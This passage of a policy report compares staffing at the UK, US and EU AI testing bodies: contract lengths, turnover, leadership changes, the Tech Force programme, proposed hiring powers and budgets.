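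The EU examines conflicts earlier. Its Staff Regulations require candidates to declare them before the Commission recruits them. Once in post, staff may not hold an interest large enough to threaten their independence in a company under the Commission's authority. The UK relies more on each department's judgement, and the Civil Service Commission found in its 2024 review that the results were uneven.

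The UK, US and EU also have different rules on the jobs staff take after leaving. Under the UK's Business Appointment Rules, former civil servants may need approval for a new job for up to two years after they leave, and for most grades their former department decides. Former EU staff must notify their institution of any job they plan to take within two years. The institution can forbid the job or set conditions if the work relates to what they did in their last three years of service. The UK and EU rules apply to the job itself, so in principle they could delay an engineer's move to a company whose model she had just tested.

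US law mostly restricts former officials' contact with the government. PolicyRisk's *Executive Branch Post-Employment Restrictions* describes a lifetime ban on contacting the government about specific matters an official personally handled, and a one-year ban on senior officials contacting their old agency. A former official can usually join a company and advise it privately. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not appear before the SEC for a year but could still give "behind-the-scenes" advice, as POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* pointed out.

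The one-year ban would cover almost none of the US center's engineers. It applies only to staff whose pay reaches a threshold, which was about $195,000 in 2025, and the supplement for expensive cities does not count towards it. The center caps pay, including that supplement, at about the same amount, so even an engineer at the top of the scale would fall below the threshold.

A ban on contacting former colleagues would not achieve much in her case anyway. A company would learn from her how the center tests models and, perhaps, what its rivals are about to release. Confidentiality rules protect that information better than a contact ban would.

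Longer bans might reduce the incentive to please a future employer, but they would also make the job less attractive. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated that abolishing the US one-year restriction would raise recruitment by only 0.1% and regulatory leniency by 1.3%, which suggests the present rule deters few recruits. But their model covers the whole federal government, and an AI engineer with several offers would probably mind a ban more than the average official.

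CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) summarises a study of 6,430 directors and executives at large American companies. Of these, 495 had worked in government, but only 128 had stayed in the same sector when they moved. The researchers argue that limits should vary with the agency and the job.

An AI testing body could require a short wait before joining a company only for staff who had recently tested that company's models or negotiated with it. Paying a UK institute engineer on £135,000 to wait six months would cost about £67,500, before pension and other employment costs. Paying for the wait would make the engineer less likely to refuse the government job.

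## Staff turnover and continuity

Specialists may leave an AI testing body because their contracts end, they prefer to be elsewhere, or they are removed. Their colleagues lose the same knowledge in each case, but the remedies differ. A longer contract would keep an engineer who wanted to stay, but it would do little to keep one whose family was moving abroad or a director whom the White House no longer wanted.

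### A simple model of turnover

If a team stays the same size, hires at a steady pace and gives everyone a contract of T years that nobody renews, it has to replace 1/T of its staff each year. The table applies this to 90 specialists, roughly the UK institute's technical staff in August 2025. It uses contracts of two years, the usual term at the UK institute, four years, the limit for the US center's direct hires, and six years, the limit for contract agents at the EU AI Office. All the numbers are illustrative.

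| Contract length | Recruits needed a year if nobody renews | If half renew once, for the same length | If nobody renews and a fifth resign each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two years | 45 | 30 | 50 |
| Four years | 22 or 23 | 15 | 30 or 31 |
| Six years | 15 | 10 | 24 |

Renewals reduce recruitment by lengthening the average stay. If half the staff on two-year terms stay for a second term, the average rises from two years to three, and the team needs 30 recruits a year instead of 45. The renewal column is mostly hypothetical for longer contracts, because the EU limit cannot be extended and the US center would have to advertise the job again.

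Longer contracts reduce recruitment less when staff resign early. If nobody resigns, moving from two-year to six-year terms cuts the number of recruits needed by two-thirds. If a fifth of staff resign at the end of each year, the same change cuts it by only about half, because many people leave within the first two years anyway.

Turnover also affects how much of the team is still learning the job. If a newcomer needs six months to learn it, a quarter of a team on two-year terms is still learning at any time, compared with a twelfth of a team on six-year terms.

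The effects of fixed-term contracts appear late in a growing team. A body that hires four engineers a month on two-year terms will have 96 after two years. From then on, four contracts end each month, so hiring at the same rate no longer increases the team's size.

The UK institute's technical team began to grow more slowly after August 2025, about two years after the taskforce started hiring. This may be partly because the first contracts were running out.

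### Renewals and resignations at the UK institute

Public records do not show the institute's attrition rate or how many of its staff moved to permanent posts. There is little evidence on renewals. Under the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions Forms*, a department needs the Commission's approval to extend a senior-paid exception it had previously agreed.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) records four extensions in September 2025, and its January 2026 edition records five more. None was at the UK institute. But these editions cover only two months, the Commission lists appointments under class approvals separately, and staff below the pay threshold appear on neither list.

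Staff retention will be easier to judge in 2027. If the institute's 15 listed recruits started work around the dates when DSIT reported them, their 24-month terms will end between April and October that year. The terms of the heads of testing and alignment will end first, and six others will end in October.

Two years is not an absolute limit, so DSIT could have asked for longer terms. In September 2025 the Commission approved a five-year temporary appointment for the Ministry of Defence's national armaments director. DSIT might have found it harder to justify five years for the institute's engineers on grounds of urgency.

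Even people who answered a public advert could be hired on these terms. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute advertised a technical job lasting 12 to 24 months and labelled it "Temporary (not fair and open)". The person hired would still have had to enter a formal competition to stay permanently.

The best-documented departures were voluntary. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and formally started in April 2024. About two years later, he announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was returning to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, though he called the institute his favourite job so far. He planned to start a nonprofit for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, and to keep advising the institute.

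Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create the institute, left government in August 2024 after two years, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). The institute's careers page lists Yarin Gal as a former research director. A permanent contract would probably not have kept Irving, given his reasons for leaving. It is impossible to tell whether one would have kept Rajkumar or Gal.

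Irving's account also gives some idea of what a body loses when a senior scientist leaves. At first he spent about 80% of his advisory time on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, but by the end he spent about 80% of it on broader questions across most of the research teams. Unlike a new engineer, who can take over a test from written notes, a new chief scientist has to learn what every team is doing before advising them.

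In 2026 the institute advertised for a Chief Research Officer to lead it alongside the director and set its technical direction. It may have wanted to replace some of what it lost when Irving left and Jade Leung gave up her full-time posts.

### Three directors in three years

Ollie Ilott, the institute's founding director, was promoted out of the role. In August 2025 he became DSIT's interim director general for AI, with responsibilities that still included the institute, according to his government biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. His successor could therefore still ask him about the reasons for the institute's earlier decisions.

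Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, took over as interim director that autumn (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). He returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete replaced him (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026).

De Zoete had helped to set up the institute and had been back in government since March as a part-time adviser on AI and investment, according to Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*. His chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, had been there longer. He was head of safety in the original taskforce and later led the institute's research teams, according to his biography, *Nate Burnikell*.

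The AI Security Institute lists Ian Hogarth as its chair on a web page that includes leaders appointed in August and September 2026. This suggests that he stayed in the role after his recorded term ended in December 2025. But the page also places the institute within DSIT, which the government abolished in July 2026, so parts of it are out of date.

The abolition also disrupted continuity by moving the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords that such reorganisations take 12 months, "an eternity in AI", and asked for reassurance that the institute would keep its momentum, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. Even staff who stayed lost time dealing with a new parent organisation, and it is unclear whether DSIT's permission to hire under class approvals moved with the institute.

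### The dismissals at NIST in 2025

In the US, dismissals were much less severe than feared. On 19 February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs imminently, which would gut the AI Safety Institute. Probationary staff are mostly recent recruits, whom an agency can dismiss more easily than established employees.

Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that about 500 NIST employees could be fired. Some had already received verbal notice, but officials had not settled on a final number. NIST had roughly 3,400 employees, according to Fortune (2025), so firing 500 would have removed about one in seven.

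The AI institute was especially exposed to cuts aimed at recent recruits because it was new. In *ARI Opposes Firing of NIST Staff*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie expected the institute to lose more than half its staff because it had hired many of them within the past year. In *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, argued that cutting recent recruits made no sense at NIST because most of its experts on catastrophic AI risks had only just left the private sector.

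On 3 March the Department of Commerce dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 2% of NIST's staff. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked in the offices that administer the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises semiconductor manufacturing, and none of the 73 were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave the same numbers but described the 42 as hired under the Act's special powers, which covered scientists, engineers and other professionals. Neither report states where the other 31 worked or identifies anyone dismissed from the AI institute.

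The AI institute therefore does not seem to have lost half its staff to dismissals. NIST may have spared technical employees after the public objections, or 500 may have been only the worst case. Some people may also have found other jobs while waiting to learn whether they would be fired, and a count of dismissals would not include them.

The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left that February. She had chaired the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, and that post stayed vacant until members elected Ilott in July, according to Goo (2025), in *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. Ilott also changed jobs a month later, when he was promoted.

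### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Department of Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the US center. He left within days, and accounts differ on why and on whether he had properly started.

According to the Commerce Department, Burns was still completing his onboarding when it chose Chris Fall instead. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributed his departure to his Anthropic ties and reported that he was in the job for four days.

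Commerce's statement is compatible with the Post's account, because Commerce did not explain what was wrong with the original direction. Anthropic had also refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Post's explanation is probably right, although the National Security Agency was reportedly using an Anthropic model at the time, so the government was not avoiding the company altogether.

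Burns would have overseen tests of models made by Anthropic, his former employer, which was a legitimate concern. But his career was easy to check before anyone offered him the job, and he could have stood aside from decisions about the company. If past work at an AI company in dispute with the government rules a candidate out, the center will have to choose its director from an even smaller field, and good candidates may hesitate to leave a company for a job they could lose within a week.

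### A center without a permanent director

Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. But the department's April statement, as quoted by Mitchell, called him the center's "next Director" and didn't mention a short term. Either the plan changed or Commerce had replaced Burns with a temporary director.

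Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, then also became the center's acting director. Commerce expected to announce a permanent successor within weeks, but there was still none in early November. Raman also runs NIST, so he can give the center only part of his time.

Three of the center's senior officials may also be moving to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in October by Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier, around the time Burns was removed.

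Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the administration had recently asked center officials to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings the industry disliked. Supporters thought the move could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

Both could happen, and outsiders would have trouble telling, because the center had stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems. Congress had been asking why since August. An informal reporting line doesn't change anyone's contract, but it could leave engineers unsure whether their acting director or the White House decides which model they test next. If the three officials move, they will still be in government, but a center of perhaps 30 to 65 people will also lose some of its most experienced managers from its daily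 work.

### Which losses did the contracts cause?

Asking whether a permanent employee in the same position would also have left can help separate the effect of a hiring arrangement from the effect of politics.

| Loss | Would a permanent contract have prevented it? |
| --- | --- |
| A UK specialist whose two-year term ends | Yes, if she wanted to stay |
| Irving's resignation | Probably not, because he left for family reasons |
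| Ilott's promotion and Beaumont's return to GCHQ | No, because career officials also change posts |
| The 73 dismissals at NIST | Mostly not, because new permanent staff also serve probation |
| Burns's removal | No, because political leaders wanted someone else |
| Fall's resignation | Unclear, because accounts of his intended term differ |

By this test, short contracts caused few of the documented losses. This is partly because the press reports the departures of directors but usually not those of engineers whose contracts expire. Losses caused by the UK's two-year terms would mostly be among staff who are never named in public.

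Rapid hiring made NIST's AI testing body more vulnerable to dismissals of new staff. When a body recruits most of its staff in one year, most of them are on probation at the same time, whether their jobs are temporary or permanent. If the government then dismisses the newest employees across an agency, the new body could lose half its team, while an older office loses a few people.

Short contracts can also make it easier to remove staff for political reasons. If an administration disliked the findings of a direct hire at the US center, it could leave her first-year certification unsigned, and her departure would look like an ordinary end of contract.

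Fixed-term contracts are also partly responsible for some resignations. An engineer with six months left has to start looking for work, and if she takes another job before her contract ends, her employer will record that she resigned. She might never have looked if she had known she could stay.

In its guidance for federal agencies, the US General Services Administration (GSA) warns that AI specialists are unlikely to stay if their work does not clearly help the agency's mission, or if the agency cannot use their skills. Researchers at the US center who can no longer publish their assessments may well stop finding their jobs worthwhile before their contracts end, and longer contracts would not solve that problem.

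### The case for short terms

AI changes so quickly that a recruit's knowledge can go out of date. Tarassenko counted three generations of frontier models in 12 months. At that rate, about six generations would appear during a two-year appointment and about 18 during a six-year one. An engineer who arrives from an AI company this year knows how developers train models now, but a colleague who left the industry in 2020 may not.

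This argument is weaker for people who test unreleased models every week, since their job keeps them up to date. It applies better to managers who no longer do technical work, but their contacts and experience are also the hardest to replace.

Short terms make it easier to recruit specialists who would accept two years in government but not a career there. These recruits may also become useful sooner than the six months in the model above. Within days of arriving, Irving was helping to word the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. Few recruits have his experience, but good specialists do not always need a year to justify the effort of hiring them.

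Some work is temporary. The Institute for Law & AI wants the US government to be able to bring in outside experts for short periods during a crisis, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A power-grid specialist who helps for three months does not need a permanent post afterwards.

Fixed terms also limit the damage from a bad appointment, because a manager can let a weak engineer's contract end without dismissing them. This matters more when the department hired the engineer without open competition.

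Letting every contract expire removes poor recruits, but if one recruit in ten is poor, it also removes nine good ones for each poor one. If the rules allowed renewal, a review before the end of the term would identify the poor recruits and let the others stay. The review would have to happen early, because an engineer who hears in month 23 of a two-year contract that she can stay has probably already accepted another job.

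A testing body can reduce the disruption each departure causes. The UK institute has released Inspect, its software for running model evaluations, as open source, and researchers around the world now use it, so a successor may already know the institute's main tool. Hiring the successor two months before the predecessor leaves would also give them time to work together. At the bottom of the institute's Level 5 pay range, that overlap would cost about £17,500 in salary.

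Both measures suit some jobs better than others. The UK institute's chief information security officer has the same 24-month term as its research engineers. Fresh ideas from industry are useful in that post too, but companies share their unreleased models with the institute partly because they trust its security, and each new officer would have to earn that trust again.

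## Which arrangements can be copied elsewhere

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up AI institutes similar to Britain's, according to The New York Times. Jade Leung met government leaders in Australia in 2025, and Australia opened a center the following year. Hiring rules are harder to copy than the idea of an institute because they depend on each country's employment law.

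A government that wants to copy a hiring arrangement needs the legal power to use it, or a way to create that power. The arrangement also has to work without its original backer, such as a prime minister who wanted results before a summit. Finally, it has to keep working when many public bodies use it, since a privilege that attracts engineers to one institute may achieve little if every ministry offers it.

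| Device | Legal power | Without the original sponsor | With many users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK class approvals | Needs a law that permits exceptions and a regulator to set conditions | Works | Doubtful, because the regulator has to monitor every user |
| Pay allowance | Available in many systems, but not under the EU's fixed grades | Works so far | Weak, because public bodies bid against each other |
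| Outside chair | Easy to create | Needs a new sponsor each time | Fails, because a prime minister has time for only a few people |
| Borrowed staff | Exists in the UK, US and EU | Works while lenders are willing | Limited by the number of possible lenders |
| US direct hire | Exists in the US; other countries may need a new law | Works | Works if each body has funded posts |
| EU contract agents | Specific to the EU, but most governments can offer fixed-term contracts | Works | Works, but does little for speed or pay |

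### Class approvals outside the institute

The Civil Service Commission reported in January 2026 that it had extended class approvals to other organisations, but did not name them. Its published list for April to September 2025 gives some idea of who they are. Apart from the institute's recruits, everyone on the list was on secondment, including a school improvement adviser at the Department for Education.

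The Civil Service Commission counts a secondment as an exception even if the department chose the person through open competition. The list also includes bulk approvals of named people, so some of these secondments may not have come under class approvals. The list therefore contains no clear case of another body using class approvals as the institute did, to hire its own specialists quickly. The Commission also hasn't published hiring times or other results for the organisations that adopted class approvals.

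Class approvals seem able to survive a change of government, since all 15 of the institute's listed appointments came after Rishi Sunak left office.

It is unclear whether class approvals would work if most departments had them. According to the Civil Service Commission, departments made 4,498 of 60,544 civil service appointments by exception in 2024–25. This was about 7%, almost the same share as the year before, so the pilot had not made exceptions more common overall. But the Commission describes class approvals as rare. If it had to monitor 30 departments, it would need more staff or would have to check each one less often.

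The regulator may be harder to copy than the hiring exception. In a week, a parliament could pass a clause permitting appointments without competition. But without an independent body to set conditions and publish names, the clause would mainly let ministers appoint their friends.

### Chairs and loans

Britain has used the outside-chair model for vaccines, for AI testing and, in 2026, for promoting AI in government. Each chair had a prime minister's backing, so the model can continue after its first sponsor leaves, but it probably needs another one. It also works partly because few people have such direct access to the prime minister. If 20 chairs could all phone to settle disputes, they would soon have to wait for a meeting.

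Most governments can borrow staff, but only a few universities and nonprofits employ people who can test frontier models. A nonprofit with 30 researchers might lend two to one government, but it could not lend two to each of ten governments.

Staff loan schemes also need someone in government to keep running them. A US scheme let cybersecurity staff work temporarily at other agencies, and 13 agencies had joined by May 2026. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has in effect halted it because OPM's priorities changed, according to HSToday's *GAO*, a summary of findings by Congress's audit office.

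### Homeland Security's own pay system

In 2014 Congress let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) create a separate hiring and pay system for cybersecurity staff. The system was designed to follow the job market more closely, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Set To Launch Cybersecurity Service For Workforce*. DHS didn't launch it until 2021 and took another six months to hire the first person.

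By June 2024 DHS had made 345 job offers and employed 189 people through the system, according to Government Executive's *DHS cyber hiring program got off on the wrong foot* (2024). It still had almost 2,000 cybersecurity vacancies. FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge* reports that a later review by the department's inspector general put the total at several hundred hires, against an estimate of 2,000.

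Eric Hysen, the department's chief information officer, admitted to Congress that the launch had taken too long. He also reported that 94% of recruits had stayed for two years. That is a good retention rate, but very few recruits had joined early enough to be counted.

Getting the legal power to offer special pay was evidently easier than building a new pay system. The UK institute avoided most of that work by adding an allowance to an existing salary scale, and it was advertising the higher pay within months. A government that needs 50 specialists would probably do better to copy the UK approach than to build a new system.

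However, an allowance can end up going to people it was not meant for. The inspector general found that DHS's cybersecurity agency had paid retention money to employees without mission-critical cybersecurity backgrounds, according to FedScoop's *DHS watchdog finds mismanagement in critical cyber talent program*. Managers are likely to stretch the definition of a specialist because it is unpleasant to pay an allowance to one colleague and refuse it to another.

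Higher pay also does less good if it only moves people between public bodies. At least two members of the EU AI Office joined the UK institute in 2025, according to Transformer. If every testing body raised its pay by £20,000, some recruits would come from companies, but part of the money would go on competing for people who already work for a government.

### The US Tech Force

In December 2025 OPM launched the US Tech Force, which aims to bring 1,000 technologists a year into federal agencies for one- or two-year terms. OPM recruits and tests candidates centrally, and agencies choose from a shared list. Agencies appoint them under Schedule A, a hiring authority that does not require agencies to rank applicants, as the Institute for Law & AI explains in *US Tech Force*.

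Scott Kupor, OPM's director, suggested that the first 1,000 Tech Force technologists could be hired by the end of March 2026. By May, agencies had hired 180 to 200 people, but only 10 had started work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). About 60 were at work by June and about 500 by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). If the programme kept adding almost 90 people a month, as it has since June, it would reach 1,000 in about May 2027.

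That is slower than the target but faster than President Biden's AI hiring drive, which brought in around 250 people in its first year.

In May, about 95% of the people hired were still waiting to start. Letting agencies skip the ranking of applicants does not shorten a delay that comes after hiring. Security clearances alone typically take two to six months, or longer. Agencies were also unused to hiring from a central list, and some personnel officials wrongly thought that laid-off federal workers had priority for the jobs. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's cloud security programme, also blamed veterans' preference in a LinkedIn post, which led to him being temporarily put on leave.

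Other parts of the government copied the idea before it met its first target. OPM launched a version for NASA in March. The Pentagon followed in June with "War Force", which operates under the main programme (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*).

The Tech Force may depend heavily on the current administration. An older scheme for young technologists, the U.S. Digital Corps, had not taken on a new class since President Trump returned to office, and the Presidential Management Fellows programme ended in 2025. The underlying hiring powers tend to last longer, as OPM's direct-hire authority for AI jobs has.

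Another weakness is that agencies have to pay Tech Force fellows from their own budgets. Under the Presidential Management Fellows programme, agencies paid OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired. Over the programme's last ten years, on average, half the finalists did not get a federal job, and LawAI thinks the fee was one reason. A country that copies the central list should probably fund the posts centrally too.

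Tech Force fellows earn $150,000 to $200,000, compared with a starting salary of $86,000 for the Digital Corps in Washington. An early-career fellow could earn more than an engineer at the bottom of the US center's advertised range, about $120,600 on the 2025 pay tables. The Tech Force mostly modernises government computer systems, so it could draw engineers away from model testing unless the center takes fellows itself.

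An AI testing body should not copy the arrangement for managers. About 40 companies are partners in the programme, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's public-sector business. Their managers can take leave to work for the government while keeping deferred pay, often including shares they will receive later. A manager with OpenAI shares due next year would have a financial interest in any test of an OpenAI model, and standing aside from those tests would leave her with much less to do.

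### Proposed hiring powers for the US center

NIST can appoint up to 15 "critical technical experts" outside the normal hiring and pay rules, but this power expires five years after its enactment. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in February, would raise the limit to 30 and extend the power to the end of 2035. The limit would cover all of NIST, so NIST's AI testing center would have to compete with other laboratories for the positions.

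The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give the center 15 such experts of its own. The commerce secretary could pay them up to the vice president's official salary, which was roughly $290,000 in 2025. The center's present limit is about $195,000. Paying all 15 the maximum would cost about $4.4 million a year, just over a fifth of the $20 million the bill would authorise.

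This power should be much easier to use than the DHS system because the secretary could set 15 salaries one at a time. It would also matter to a center with perhaps 30 to 65 staff, particularly for recruiting team leaders. But NIST already had a similar power while the center stayed small, and it is unclear whether any of NIST's existing 15 positions went to the center.

The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June, according to Roll Call. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, had proposed removing the limit on experts and raising the budget to $100 million a year, but withdrew both amendments.

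The bill would also allow staff exchanges with similar institutes in friendly countries. A British engineer might then work at the center while still employed in London, although the bill does not explain how the center's citizenship rule would apply. The section that establishes the center would expire after five years, so it would be hard to promise anyone a long career there.

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan had circulated a more generous draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would give the center $300 million over three years and let it pay experts above the usual limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The bill they later introduced kept only the draft's provisions on audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. A separate AI Talent Act,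 announced by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2025), deals with technical hiring across the government.

None of these proposals appears to have become law. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Comparing budgets

The UK institute's £360 million (about $480 million) covers several years, so the 48-fold difference between it and the $10 million that Congress gave the US center for 2026 overstates the annual gap. The Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, put the center's annual allocation at about one-eighth of the institute's, which implies that the institute gets roughly $80 million a year.

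| Body | Reported money | Period | Rough annual amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK institute | £360 million | Several years | $80 million |
| US center | $10 million from Congress and a $10 million loan | One year for the first, two for the loan | $15 million |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | Not stated | $55 million if it covers one year, $18 million if three |

On these figures, the UK institute has five to eight times the US center's annual funding, depending on whether the loan is counted, and more than three times its staff. The institute's budget is about $400,000 per person for roughly 200 people, and the center's is between $230,000 and $500,000 per person, depending on how many staff it actually has. Some of this money pays for computing and research rather than salaries, but money alone could still explain why the institute is larger.

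The EU figure is too uncertain to support a similar calculation, and only part of the AI Office's budget pays for supervising AI models.

### Why three cases are not enough

Ian Hogarth told Transformer that the UK institute could act like "great startups within government". Freedom from ordinary hiring rules may well have helped it grow, but it had other advantages too. Sunak backed it personally, and the summit gave it a deadline. It had a larger budget than the US center, could hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, and did not have to enforce a law.

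The UK, US and EU are too few cases to show how many staff the hiring exceptions added. Even if the exceptions, the pay allowance and these five advantages each added a fixed number, a researcher would have to estimate seven effects and a starting size from only three staff totals. The institute has at least 130 more people than the center, and the exceptions might account for 100 of them or for none.

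The arrangements are hard to copy individually because their advantages affect each other. A hiring exception or direct-hire authority, for example, is of little use without money for a salary.

Having no law to enforce is not enough to produce a large team. Neither the UK nor the US body enforces a law, but only the UK's team is large. Enforcement could still help explain the EU's difficulties, since the AI Office needs lawyers and investigators as well as engineers.

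Comparing teams within one government would be more useful than adding Australia or Japan, which would bring more differences as well as more cases. The Civil Service Commission introduced and then expanded class approvals at the institute while the advertised pay range barely changed. DSIT could publish monthly applications, offers, refusals and start dates from before and after each change, both for the institute and for a government team that hired similar engineers through open competition. If hiring sped up only at the institute, class approvals would be the likely cause, provided its budget had not grown at the same time.

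The Tech Force is another good comparison, because agencies choose from the same list, at the same grade and under the same hiring authority. If recruits waited much longer to start at some agencies than at others, the cause would probably be the agencies' own procedures, clearance requirements or budgets. OPM would need to publish the dates for each agency, as well as the national total, to make this comparison possible.

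A lottery would give the clearest answer. If 20 teams qualified for class approvals and the Commission could monitor only 10, it could pick 10 at random and compare hiring in the two groups a year later. With so few teams, the experiment would detect only a large effect, but a government deciding whether to rewrite its hiring law mostly needs to know whether the effect is large.

Borrowed staff need different records. The U.S. Senate bill would require inspectors general to count the fellows, contractors and consultants who work for agencies under the bill but are not federal employees, and to report each year who paid them and what work they did.
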